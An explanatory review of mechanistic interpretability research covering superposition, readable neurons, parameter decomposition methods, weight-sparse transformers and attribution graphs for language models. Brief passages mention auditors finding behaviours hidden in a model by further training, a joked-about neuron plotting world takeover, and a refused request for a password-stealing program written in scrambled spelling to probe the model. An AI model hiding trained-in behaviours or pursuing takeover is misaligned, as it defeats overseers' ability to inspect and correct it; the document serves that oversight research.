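If neurons are mostly readable, superposition could still exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that well-trained transformers at or close to full capacity use superposition in the residual stream, but not in their layers of neurons (MLP layers). She thinks a network with spare capacity has no need to compress features. The residual stream has to carry everything that any later layer might need, so the pressure to save space is much greater there. If the neurons also used overlapping directions, she argues, the interference would add up to too much noise, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a model's weights into simple components, that found fewer components in use in the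 MLP layers than there are neurons.

There is direct evidence of superposition in the residual stream. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes measurements by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of output tokens, but its residual stream has only a few thousand numbers per position. The researchers found that the models still represent every token, with overlapping directions, and that the overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the stream's width m grows, as their theory of superposition predicts.

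Evidence that neurons *compute* in superposition has become weaker. One small network appeared to calculate 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an accident in the set-up, which mixed the inputs into the training targets. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

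Linsefors's division would reconcile much of the evidence. A neuron that reads from a crowded residual stream will pick up some interference from features that overlap with the one it detects, which might account for some of the weak, unrelated activations that make the audits so sensitive to their thresholds. The division would also leave learned features a role in describing the residual stream, which has no neurons. She presents this view as her current belief, and only her argument about the number of components rests on a measurement of a real model.

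### Readable neurons and a complete picture

Sparse autoencoders lost favour largely because simpler methods beat them at practical jobs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) put neurons through a similar comparison in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Individual neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by further training. For detection alone, a probe is still the better choice if labelled examples exist. But neurons need no examples or extra training, and they leave no reconstruction error because they are the network's own parts.

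However, the labels may not carry over between models. Nandan and colleagues found close matches for very few neurons across separately trained copies of a small language model. Researchers might have to label every new model from scratch, though AI agents make that much easier than it was in 2020.

Nanda's other objection would stand even if every label were right. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that even where people understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. In a joking example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The same problem arises with the 15 gates that compute parity, because someone who fully understands every gate but doesn't know how they are wired together can't tell what the network computes.

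Cammarata expects that explaining a whole network will become easier as models grow. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. So he thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than finding only the neurons behind something like deception, though he calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs. A crossword solver knows when the puzzle is finished because it has a fixed grid and one solution. An investigator of a language model has no comparable way to know that nothing important is missing, since 2 to 4 percent of poles are unexplained and the weak activations are mostly set aside.

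## Looking for parts in the weights

Neurons and learned features describe what a network represents at each layer, but not how the weights turn one layer's features into the next layer's. *Paper Summary*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes this argument by describing activations as the inputs and outputs of a model's computations, not the computations themselves. An investigator might find features for "France" and "capital city" in one layer and a feature for "Paris" in a later one, but the fact that connects them is in the weights.

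*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gave a further reason to start with the weights. A sparse autoencoder finds features that are rarely active, but its training doesn't make the connections between them few or simple. Features split as the autoencoder's dictionary grows, so a larger dictionary leaves more connections to explain, even if the layer only rotates its input. Braun and colleagues wanted components that correspond to "steps in the neural network's algorithm".

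Neurons already divide up the weights, since each neuron has its own incoming and outgoing weights. Braun and colleagues rejected this division because it gives long descriptions made of polysemantic parts. That objection is weaker now that neurons look easier to interpret, but a single computation can still involve many neurons or several layers.

### Three requirements and a small matrix

*Parameter decomposition* relies on most of a network being idle on any one input. A prompt about cooking doesn't need the fact that the sky is blue, so removing the weights that store this fact should leave the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues required the components to be:

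- faithful, so that they add up to the original weights
- minimal, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input
- simple, so that each involves as little machinery as possible

The network that stores three features in two neurons, along directions 120 degrees apart, is small enough to decompose by hand. Its weight matrix W has a row for each neuron and a column for each feature (A, B and C), and it splits naturally by columns:

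```
[ 1  -0.5   -0.5  ]     [ 1  0  0 ]     [ 0  -0.5   0 ]     [ 0  0  -0.5  ]
[ 0   0.87  -0.87 ]  =  [ 0  0  0 ]  +  [ 0   0.87  0 ]  +  [ 0  0  -0.87 ]
```

Each matrix on the right has *rank one*, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. A rank-one matrix detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. The middle matrix, for example, detects B and writes (−0.5, 0.87). The network then reads the features back by computing ReLU(WᵀWx), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.

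The training loss has a term for each requirement:

faithfulness = average squared difference between W and the sum of the components

minimality = squared difference between the network's output and its output with only the k most important components

simplicity = sum of σᵖ over the components in use

Here σ are a component's *singular values*, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each independent direction. A rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value. The power p is between 0 and 1, so the penalty is larger for several moderate singular values than for one large one.

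With only B present, k = 1 and p = ½, the terms for four ways of splitting the matrix are:

| Components | Faithfulness | Minimality | Simplicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three columns | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| W in one piece | 0 | 0 | 2.21 |
| The two rows | 0 | 0.06 | 1.11 |
| The three columns, all turned by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the columns achieve the best possible value on every term. W in one piece has two singular values of 1.22, so its penalty is 2 × √1.22. The rows correspond to the two neurons, and B needs both. With the second row alone, the reading for B drops from 1 to 0.75, a squared error of 0.25² ≈ 0.06. Rotating all three directions by 90 degrees leaves the output for every input unchanged but changes the weights, so the faithfulness term rules it out.

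Standard ways of factoring a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, couldn't find the three columns, because they produce at most as many components as the matrix has independent rows, and this matrix has two. Parameter decomposition has no such limit, so it can separate features in superposition.

### From attribution to random ablation

Nobody knows the right split for a real network in advance, so gradient descent has to find it by minimizing a weighted sum of the three terms. Braun and colleagues' method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output on each input, then ranked the components by that estimate. Input attribution uses the same kind of calculation, but for pixels instead of pieces of the weights.

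They tested it on toy networks whose parts they already knew. For a network with five features in two dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 percent too short. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function even though the functions shared neurons. It also worked, less cleanly, when the neurons were in two layers. (The apparent superposition in this kind of network came from an accident in its set-up, but the network can still test whether a method separates jobs that share neurons.)

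The method was impractical for larger networks. Each component was as big as the whole network, the researcher had to guess k, and the results were very sensitive to settings like this. Gradients can also give a wrong estimate of what would happen if a component were absent.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient estimate with ablation in June 2025. They split each weight matrix directly into rank-one components, which take far less memory. A small additional network predicts a *causal importance* g, from 0 to 1, for each component on each input. Training then multiplies each component by a random number m between g and 1:

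m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn evenly from 0 to 1

A component with g = 1 stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can end up at any strength, and the output should stay the same regardless. The loss penalises both changes in the output and the sum of gᵖ over all components. Without the second penalty, the additional network could mark every component as important by setting every g to 1, and the output would never change.

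The columns of the small matrix pass this test. If only B is present, its column has g = 1 and the others have g = 0. If the random strengths are m₁ for A's column and m₃ for C's, the readings before the ReLU are (−0.5m₁, 1, −0.5m₃). The ReLU turns both negative numbers into zero, so the result is (0, 1, 0) for any m₁ and m₃.

The random method found the columns in the five-feature network with less than 1 percent error in their length. It also corrected an earlier result for the network with 100 functions, which was simple enough that the researchers thought they understood it. The attribution-based method had split that network's matrix of outgoing weights into about 100 components, one for each function. The random method found a single block of rank 50 that the network uses as a whole. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey blamed the earlier result on a bad choice of the setting k.

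### A language model in 10,000 components

The networks so far were toys, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) decomposes a whole language model, using a method called *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD). The model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert between tokens and lists of numbers. The method splits the model's 24 weight matrices into up to 38,912 rank-one components. About 10,000 of these remained in use after training, and an average of 205 of those, or 2.1 percent, are needed at each position in a text.

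VPD still samples random strengths, but at each training step an *adversary* also adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unimportant components to change the output as much as possible. Suppose 50 components each add 0.1 to a word's score and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the score unchanged. Random strengths typically shift it by about 0.3, because most of the effects cancel. An adversary that removes only the 50 negative components shifts it by 5, which shows that the components did affect the output.

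Without such a check, a decomposition could be a lookup table. For each training text, someone could invent a component that produces the right output by itself and call it important for that text alone. They could then add a leftover component to make the total equal the original weights. Every output would be correct using one component per text, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. The trick fails if the unimportant components can be partly on, because the components invented for other texts then interfere with the output.

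VPD also penalizes components that are important for many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs that some rank-one components had two unrelated functions, one when their activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, like the two poles of a neuron. Restricting a component to rank one therefore doesn't guarantee that it has only one function.

The number of components in use seems to depend more on the network than on the settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000, by a slightly different count. In *transcoders*, networks that imitate a layer using a dictionary of features, they found that the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. In a test where a language model had to pick out the text that didn't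 belong among a component's texts, VPD components did about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored low importance values.

### Attention without a single head

VPD's most distinctive results concern attention, which has been hard to describe with feature dictionaries. How much weight an attention head gives an earlier position depends on how well a *query* from the current position matches a *key* from the earlier one. Researchers usually study one head at a time, but a rank-one component of the query or key matrix can cover all the heads in a layer.

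The model's second layer (layer 1) has six heads, one of which mostly attends to the previous token. Using VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found one query component and one key component behind this behaviour, both with substantial weights in other heads too. When they ablated the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Ablating other query components had almost no such effect. The heads appear to copy largely different information from the recent tokens, which may be why the behaviour is spread across several heads.

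The same query component also works with a key component for punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries, which helps heads attend to the last boundary. A more specialized query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and directs attention to an earlier "it" or "there", though it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. An investigator who labelled whole heads would have given the previous-token head a single function, and missed its other functions and the other heads it works with.

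Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether they could edit the model by changing a component. They found one that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output so that the model would predict an "o" next, making a surprised face. The edit worked without training. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked this task because a few components seemed to handle it exclusively.

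### Which components count as necessary

The adversary makes the most difference when an investigator wants to know which components produced a particular answer. Given the words "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that would preserve this prediction, once by simply switching everything else off and once with random and adversarial strengths for the rest. They then tested both sets in three ways:

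| Components kept | Probability of "her", others off | Others at random strengths | Others at adversarial strengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components are an incomplete explanation, though they look complete. They form two readable pathways, one carrying the princess's gender and one detecting the verb, and they still work if "lady" replaces "princess". But they give "her" a much higher probability than the real model does, and they leave out the computations that favour other words and the ones that counteract them. Searching with random strengths but no adversary gave 14 components, which failed the adversarial test just as badly.

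A second example shows that this matters in the real model as well as under contrived ablations. After "<u, v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. In the small set of components for this prediction, attention in layer 2 carries information about the opening bracket to the end. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer 1 attention outputs that the larger, adversarially tested set contained. The probability fell to 0.015 in the real model but stayed close to 1 when all the unimportant components were switched off. An investigator using only the second test would have concluded that layer 1 attention didn't matter.

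Many earlier methods for finding circuits switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that circuits found this way are probably too small. The princess example supports them, but 150 isn't definitive either. The number depends on how hard the adversary searches, and the drop to 0.443 means that even this set leaves something out.

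### The limits of VPD

The decomposition is robust only against a fairly weak adversary. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. Adversarial changes to the unimportant components gave a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of search, but 40 after 320. For comparison, setting every weight matrix in this model to zero gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can combine tiny effects from circuits that are effectively idle. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

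Leaving out the unimportant components also lowers performance. The original model's loss is 2.71, and using all the components gives 2.72. Using only the important ones at each position raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. This compares well with the figure of a tenth that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, since OpenAI replaced the activations of only one layer, while VPD decomposed the whole model. But the two models differ greatly in size, and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

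Circuits that are active on every input are a more basic problem, because VPD tells components apart by when the network needs them. A single component that is almost always active is no obstacle. The query and key components for previous tokens are important at 97 and nearly 100 percent of positions, and VPD found both. The difficulty comes when several circuits in the same matrix are always active together. Suppose a matrix copies two numbers unchanged. It has at least two equally good splits into rank-one components:

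```
[ 1  0 ]     [ 1  0 ]     [ 0  0 ]     [ 0.5  0.5 ]     [  0.5  -0.5 ]
[ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0  0 ]  +  [ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0.5  0.5 ]  +  [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

If the network always needs both components, the two splits are equally faithful, minimal and simple, so the method has no basis for choosing between them. For example, the 50 components of the rank-50 block in the toy network added up to the right matrix but had no particular meaning individually. In a large chatbot, this ambiguity could hide some of the most important machinery, such as a disposition that affects every word of every reply.

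### Training networks so that the parts separate

Another option is to train a network whose parts are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually raised the share of zeros until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

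To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

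The circuit for closing a string has 9 connections and 12 nodes, each a neuron or a channel that carries one number. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which closing mark is chosen. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

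Gao and colleagues tested a prediction based on the circuit for nested lists, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the sparse model close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

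The researchers chose three of the easiest tasks because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The components for nested lists have hundreds of connections outside the circuit. For harder tasks, many nodes still have more than one function.

The main drawback is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. For a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

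Follow-up work in 2026 studied such networks in more detail but did not remove that limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) restricts activations instead, keeping only the few strongest neurons in each layer on. The neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test of whether descriptions fit them. Heap and colleagues found that similar scores can be high even for random networks, so the compact circuits in these models are better evidence than the score. *Sparse Transformer* also reports that a moderately wider network can recover the lost performance, so scaling this approach may take less compute than scaling one that removes weights.

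### What this says about ordinary networks

VPD decomposes a conventionally trained dense network into components that add up to the network's actual weights, so the method's findings about attention apply to that network itself. They don't yet show that a model thousands of times larger would decompose equally well.

Weight-sparse training produces a different network, which might not solve a problem the way a dense network does. Gao and colleagues' best evidence that sparse and dense models work alike is that both made the same mistake on long lists. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with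 a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary, and they show that the dense model has a matching signal but not that it computes the signal the same way.

The sparse circuits may also be incomplete. Gao and colleagues showed that each circuit was enough for its task and that removing it seriously damaged performance. But the six components for "her" were far from the whole computation, even though they were also enough by themselves and removing just one made the full model predict "his". Correctly predicting how the full model fails is stronger evidence, because the parts outside the circuit are still running.

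Researchers could also use sparse networks to check parameter decomposition. *Sparse Transformer* already uses its readable neurons as a reference for comparing methods that learn features. Recovering the known circuits of a weight-sparse language model would be a harder test for VPD than the toy networks, and a failure would show which kinds of parts it misses.

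## Tracing how the parts combine

Labels for a network's neurons or features are like a list of a program's variables without the code that connects them. Olah (2020) used this comparison in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* to explain why labeling comes first. An investigator can't make sense of the weights between neurons without knowing which neuron stands for "is_window", "is_wheel" or "is_car".

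### A car detector in the weights

A neuron in one of InceptionV1's middle-to-late layers detects cars. Olah and colleagues could read from its incoming weights that it responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The weights encode this arrangement because the network applies the same detectors at every position in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid with one weight for each relative position.

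Suppose the grids have three rows. The weights from the window detector are 1 in the top row, 0 in the middle and −1 at the bottom, and the weights from the wheel detector are the reverse. A car with a window at the top and a wheel at the bottom produces 1 + 1 = 2. An upside-down car produces −1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. A heatmap of an ordinary car photograph might highlight the windows and wheels, but it wouldn't show that their arrangement matters. The grids show this without any photograph, and they apply to every image the network receives.

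Weights between polysemantic neurons are much harder to read. If two neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The disputed case of the car signal and the dog neurons in the next layer would be an example.

### Why weights are harder to read in language models

A feature in a transformer can affect any later layer through the residual stream, and attention can carry its effect to other positions in the text. Part of its influence on a later feature has a fixed strength, called the *virtual weight*. This is the dot product of the vector the earlier feature writes to the residual stream and the vector the later feature uses to read from it.

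In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculated virtual weights for an 18-layer research model at Anthropic and found that many of the largest made no sense. For example, a feature that promotes the names of games was strongly connected to features unrelated to games. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that never occur in the same text can have a large virtual weight between them that never affects anything. Even beyond the 99.9999th percentile of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

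Weighting each connection by how strongly its two features fire together removed much of this interference, but it also promoted some connections with extremely small virtual weights. Ameisen and colleagues therefore concentrated on the narrower problem of finding the connections that matter on a particular prompt. They present the result as an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how much each feature influenced other features and the output.

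### Building an attribution graph

The first step is to replace the MLP layers with *transcoders*, whose features are easier to interpret than neurons. A transcoder receives a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so its features take the place of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder isn't ideal for this because it reconstructs the activations at one point in the network. Tracing a path from one of its features to a feature in the next layer still means going through the neurons in between.

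Ameisen and colleagues used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the strengths of that layer's features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

and the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

W and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The training loss has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder's.

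Graphs are shorter when transcoder features can write to several layers. For an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with a missing country, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed them all into features in layer 1, but the resulting graph also left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model has that loop, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

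The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and an average of 88 were active on each token. When it replaced every MLP layer, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

A model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as a constant at each layer and position. These constants appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep the residual stream in range, using their values from the original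 model. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

With those parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

where the weight covers every direct route, including routes through the frozen attention. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature that promotes capitals and 0.5 from an error node. Their shares are 50, 37.5 and 12.5 percent. If the Texas feature receives 80 percent of its own input from "Dallas" and the rest from an error node, the influence of "Dallas" through Texas is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. Error nodes account for at least 12.5 + 0.5 × 20 = 22.5 percent. If A is a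 table of all such shares, the influence over paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The calculation uses absolute values, so a connection that inhibits a feature counts as much as one that excites it.

Researchers then prune the graph. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, which leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar ones by hand. In one prompt, the model had to complete the acronym of the invented National Digital Analytics Group. Three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered for this prompt, so they could be grouped. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groups they needed.

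Finally, the researchers change the strength of a group in the original model, often to the negative of its normal value, and compare the effects with the graph. Some agreement is close to guaranteed: if A excites B and B excites C in the graph, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the experiment also holds attention fixed and the link from A to B is a sum of fixed weights. Seeing C and the output change as well is stronger evidence that the graph is right.

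### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the state's capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

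The graph contains both routes. The Dallas features activate Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then raise the score for "Austin", partly through a third group that promotes that word. But the Dallas features also raise the score directly.

Lindsey and colleagues labelled the groups before testing them. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-promoting features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" instead weakened the capital-promoting features and hardly changed the Texas features. When they suppressed the capital-promoting features directly, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

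In the most informative experiment, Lindsey and colleagues found the model's California features by replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt. They then went back to the original prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

The swap shows that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. It doesn't show how much the model's normal answer depends on that step, because the direct route from Dallas was still there and the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features.

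Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making these graphs on open-weight models. Researchers at five organisations then compared their results in August 2025. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues' write-up of the comparison describes a graph from the much smaller model Gemma-2-2B that also has both the Texas step and the shortcut.

### How often the graphs give an answer

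Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. They had no formal test of "satisfying", and they caution that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completed with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, they could trace only 37 percent. The problem was much worse when someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a password-stealing program in scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders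 are likely to do badly on text unlike their training data, which would make them less useful for studying attacks.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't show why the model attends to one word rather than another. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word before it was "Aunt". Earlier research had already explained this mechanism in small models, so the newer method does worse on this prompt. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Tools that cover attention now exist, including one from the group OpenMOSS on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability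 software. Parameter decomposition also extends to attention.

The graphs can also miss a feature whose inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default in conversation. Features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, switch them off. A graph for a Jordan prompt contains only the active features, so Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

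When the graphs do give an answer, their predictions are moderately accurate. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature and measured the change in later ones. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. In a broader test, they made the same changes to the original model and the frozen substitute. One layer later, the two models shifted in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. Long chains in a graph therefore need more experimental support than single links.

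### Tracing neurons instead

Since the error nodes come from the transcoder, one solution is to do without it. This would also save money, since Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Their test was verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the top ones, and replaced all the others with their average activations. They then calculated

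faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same ratio should be 0.

Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests and were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used a layer's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together, and circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units. Ranking the neurons with integrated gradients worked well, but Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same value on the current input.

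The connections are less compact. Even for a task as simple as choosing between "is" and "are", the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80 percent faithfulness.

For the Dallas question, their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched Anthropic's groups in a different model. This match is weaker evidence than the interventions, because they already knew which groups to look for and left out more than 90 percent of the neurons. In the interventions, changing the strength of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. On most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

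Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons. But they just switched off all neurons below a given activation, and Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team never reported results from running its own tracing method on neurons. The newer result weakens the case for using a transcoder, at least for finding which units matter. Arora and colleagues agree that their circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They report that ADAG, their automated follow-up system, solves much of this problem by grouping and describing the neurons.

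### Is this attribution again?

These methods are all forms of attribution, and Arora and colleagues began with integrated gradients. A critic could say that researchers have only moved attribution from the inputs to the network's internal parts and kept its faults, since each graph covers one prompt and explains each feature as a sum of contributions.

The criticism is partly right. Suppose a transcoder feature receives 1 from each of two earlier features when it is active. If the transcoder feature's threshold is 1.5, it fires only when both earlier features are active, which makes it an AND. If its threshold is 0.5, either is enough, which makes it an OR. When both earlier features are active, the total is 2 with either threshold, so both graphs show the same two edges of 1. Input attribution had the same problem with functions of two symptoms.

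Freezing attention also distorts how credit is assigned. Suppose attention contributes x₁x₂ to a feature, where x₁ is how much attention a word gets and x₂ is the information it carries. With x₁ frozen, x₂ gets all the credit, even though the contribution would be zero if either factor were zero. RelP also freezes attention, but it splits the credit equally between a neuron's gate and up value, which are multiplied together. These rules are conventions, much like the choice between Shapley values and integrated gradients.

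But an investigator who looks inside the network can resolve ambiguities that input attribution can't. They can look up the threshold of the AND or OR feature, or suppress one of the earlier features and see whether the later one stays on. The swap from Texas to California is a stronger example. Someone limited to the input could replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" and get "Sacramento", but a model that had memorised both pairs of cities would also give that answer. Changing the state inside the network while the prompt still mentions Dallas can show whether the model uses the state or has memorised the pairs, which no change to the prompt can do.

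Implementation invariance requires an input attribution method to give the same result for any two networks with the same outputs. Attribution graphs can differ between such networks, because researchers train the transcoder on each layer's activations as well as measuring its effect on the answer.

The complaint that each graph covers only one prompt is harder to answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "locally valid". In the review by five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues compare them to a program's execution trace, which records how the program added 57 and 39 but not its general rule for addition.

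Features and their virtual weights do at least stay the same from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues used this by looking only at features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Once they had excluded unrelated features, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, or in 7 and 8, feed features that promote answers ending in 5. This is much closer to the car detector, since the connections hold for a whole class of inputs.

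Prompts outside arithmetic are harder to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes the word does so only in some contexts, and larger transcoders make the features narrower still. Two prompts could therefore use the same mechanism but have graphs with few features in common, a problem that grouping features by hand hides but doesn't solve.

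### Contributions across many inputs

Combining attributions from many inputs is another way around the limit of one prompt. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers with a method called CODEC. For each of 50,000 images, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel in a hidden layer of ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the network's top class. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of on activations. Each entry in its dictionary, called a *contribution mode*, is a set of channels that tend to influence the output together.

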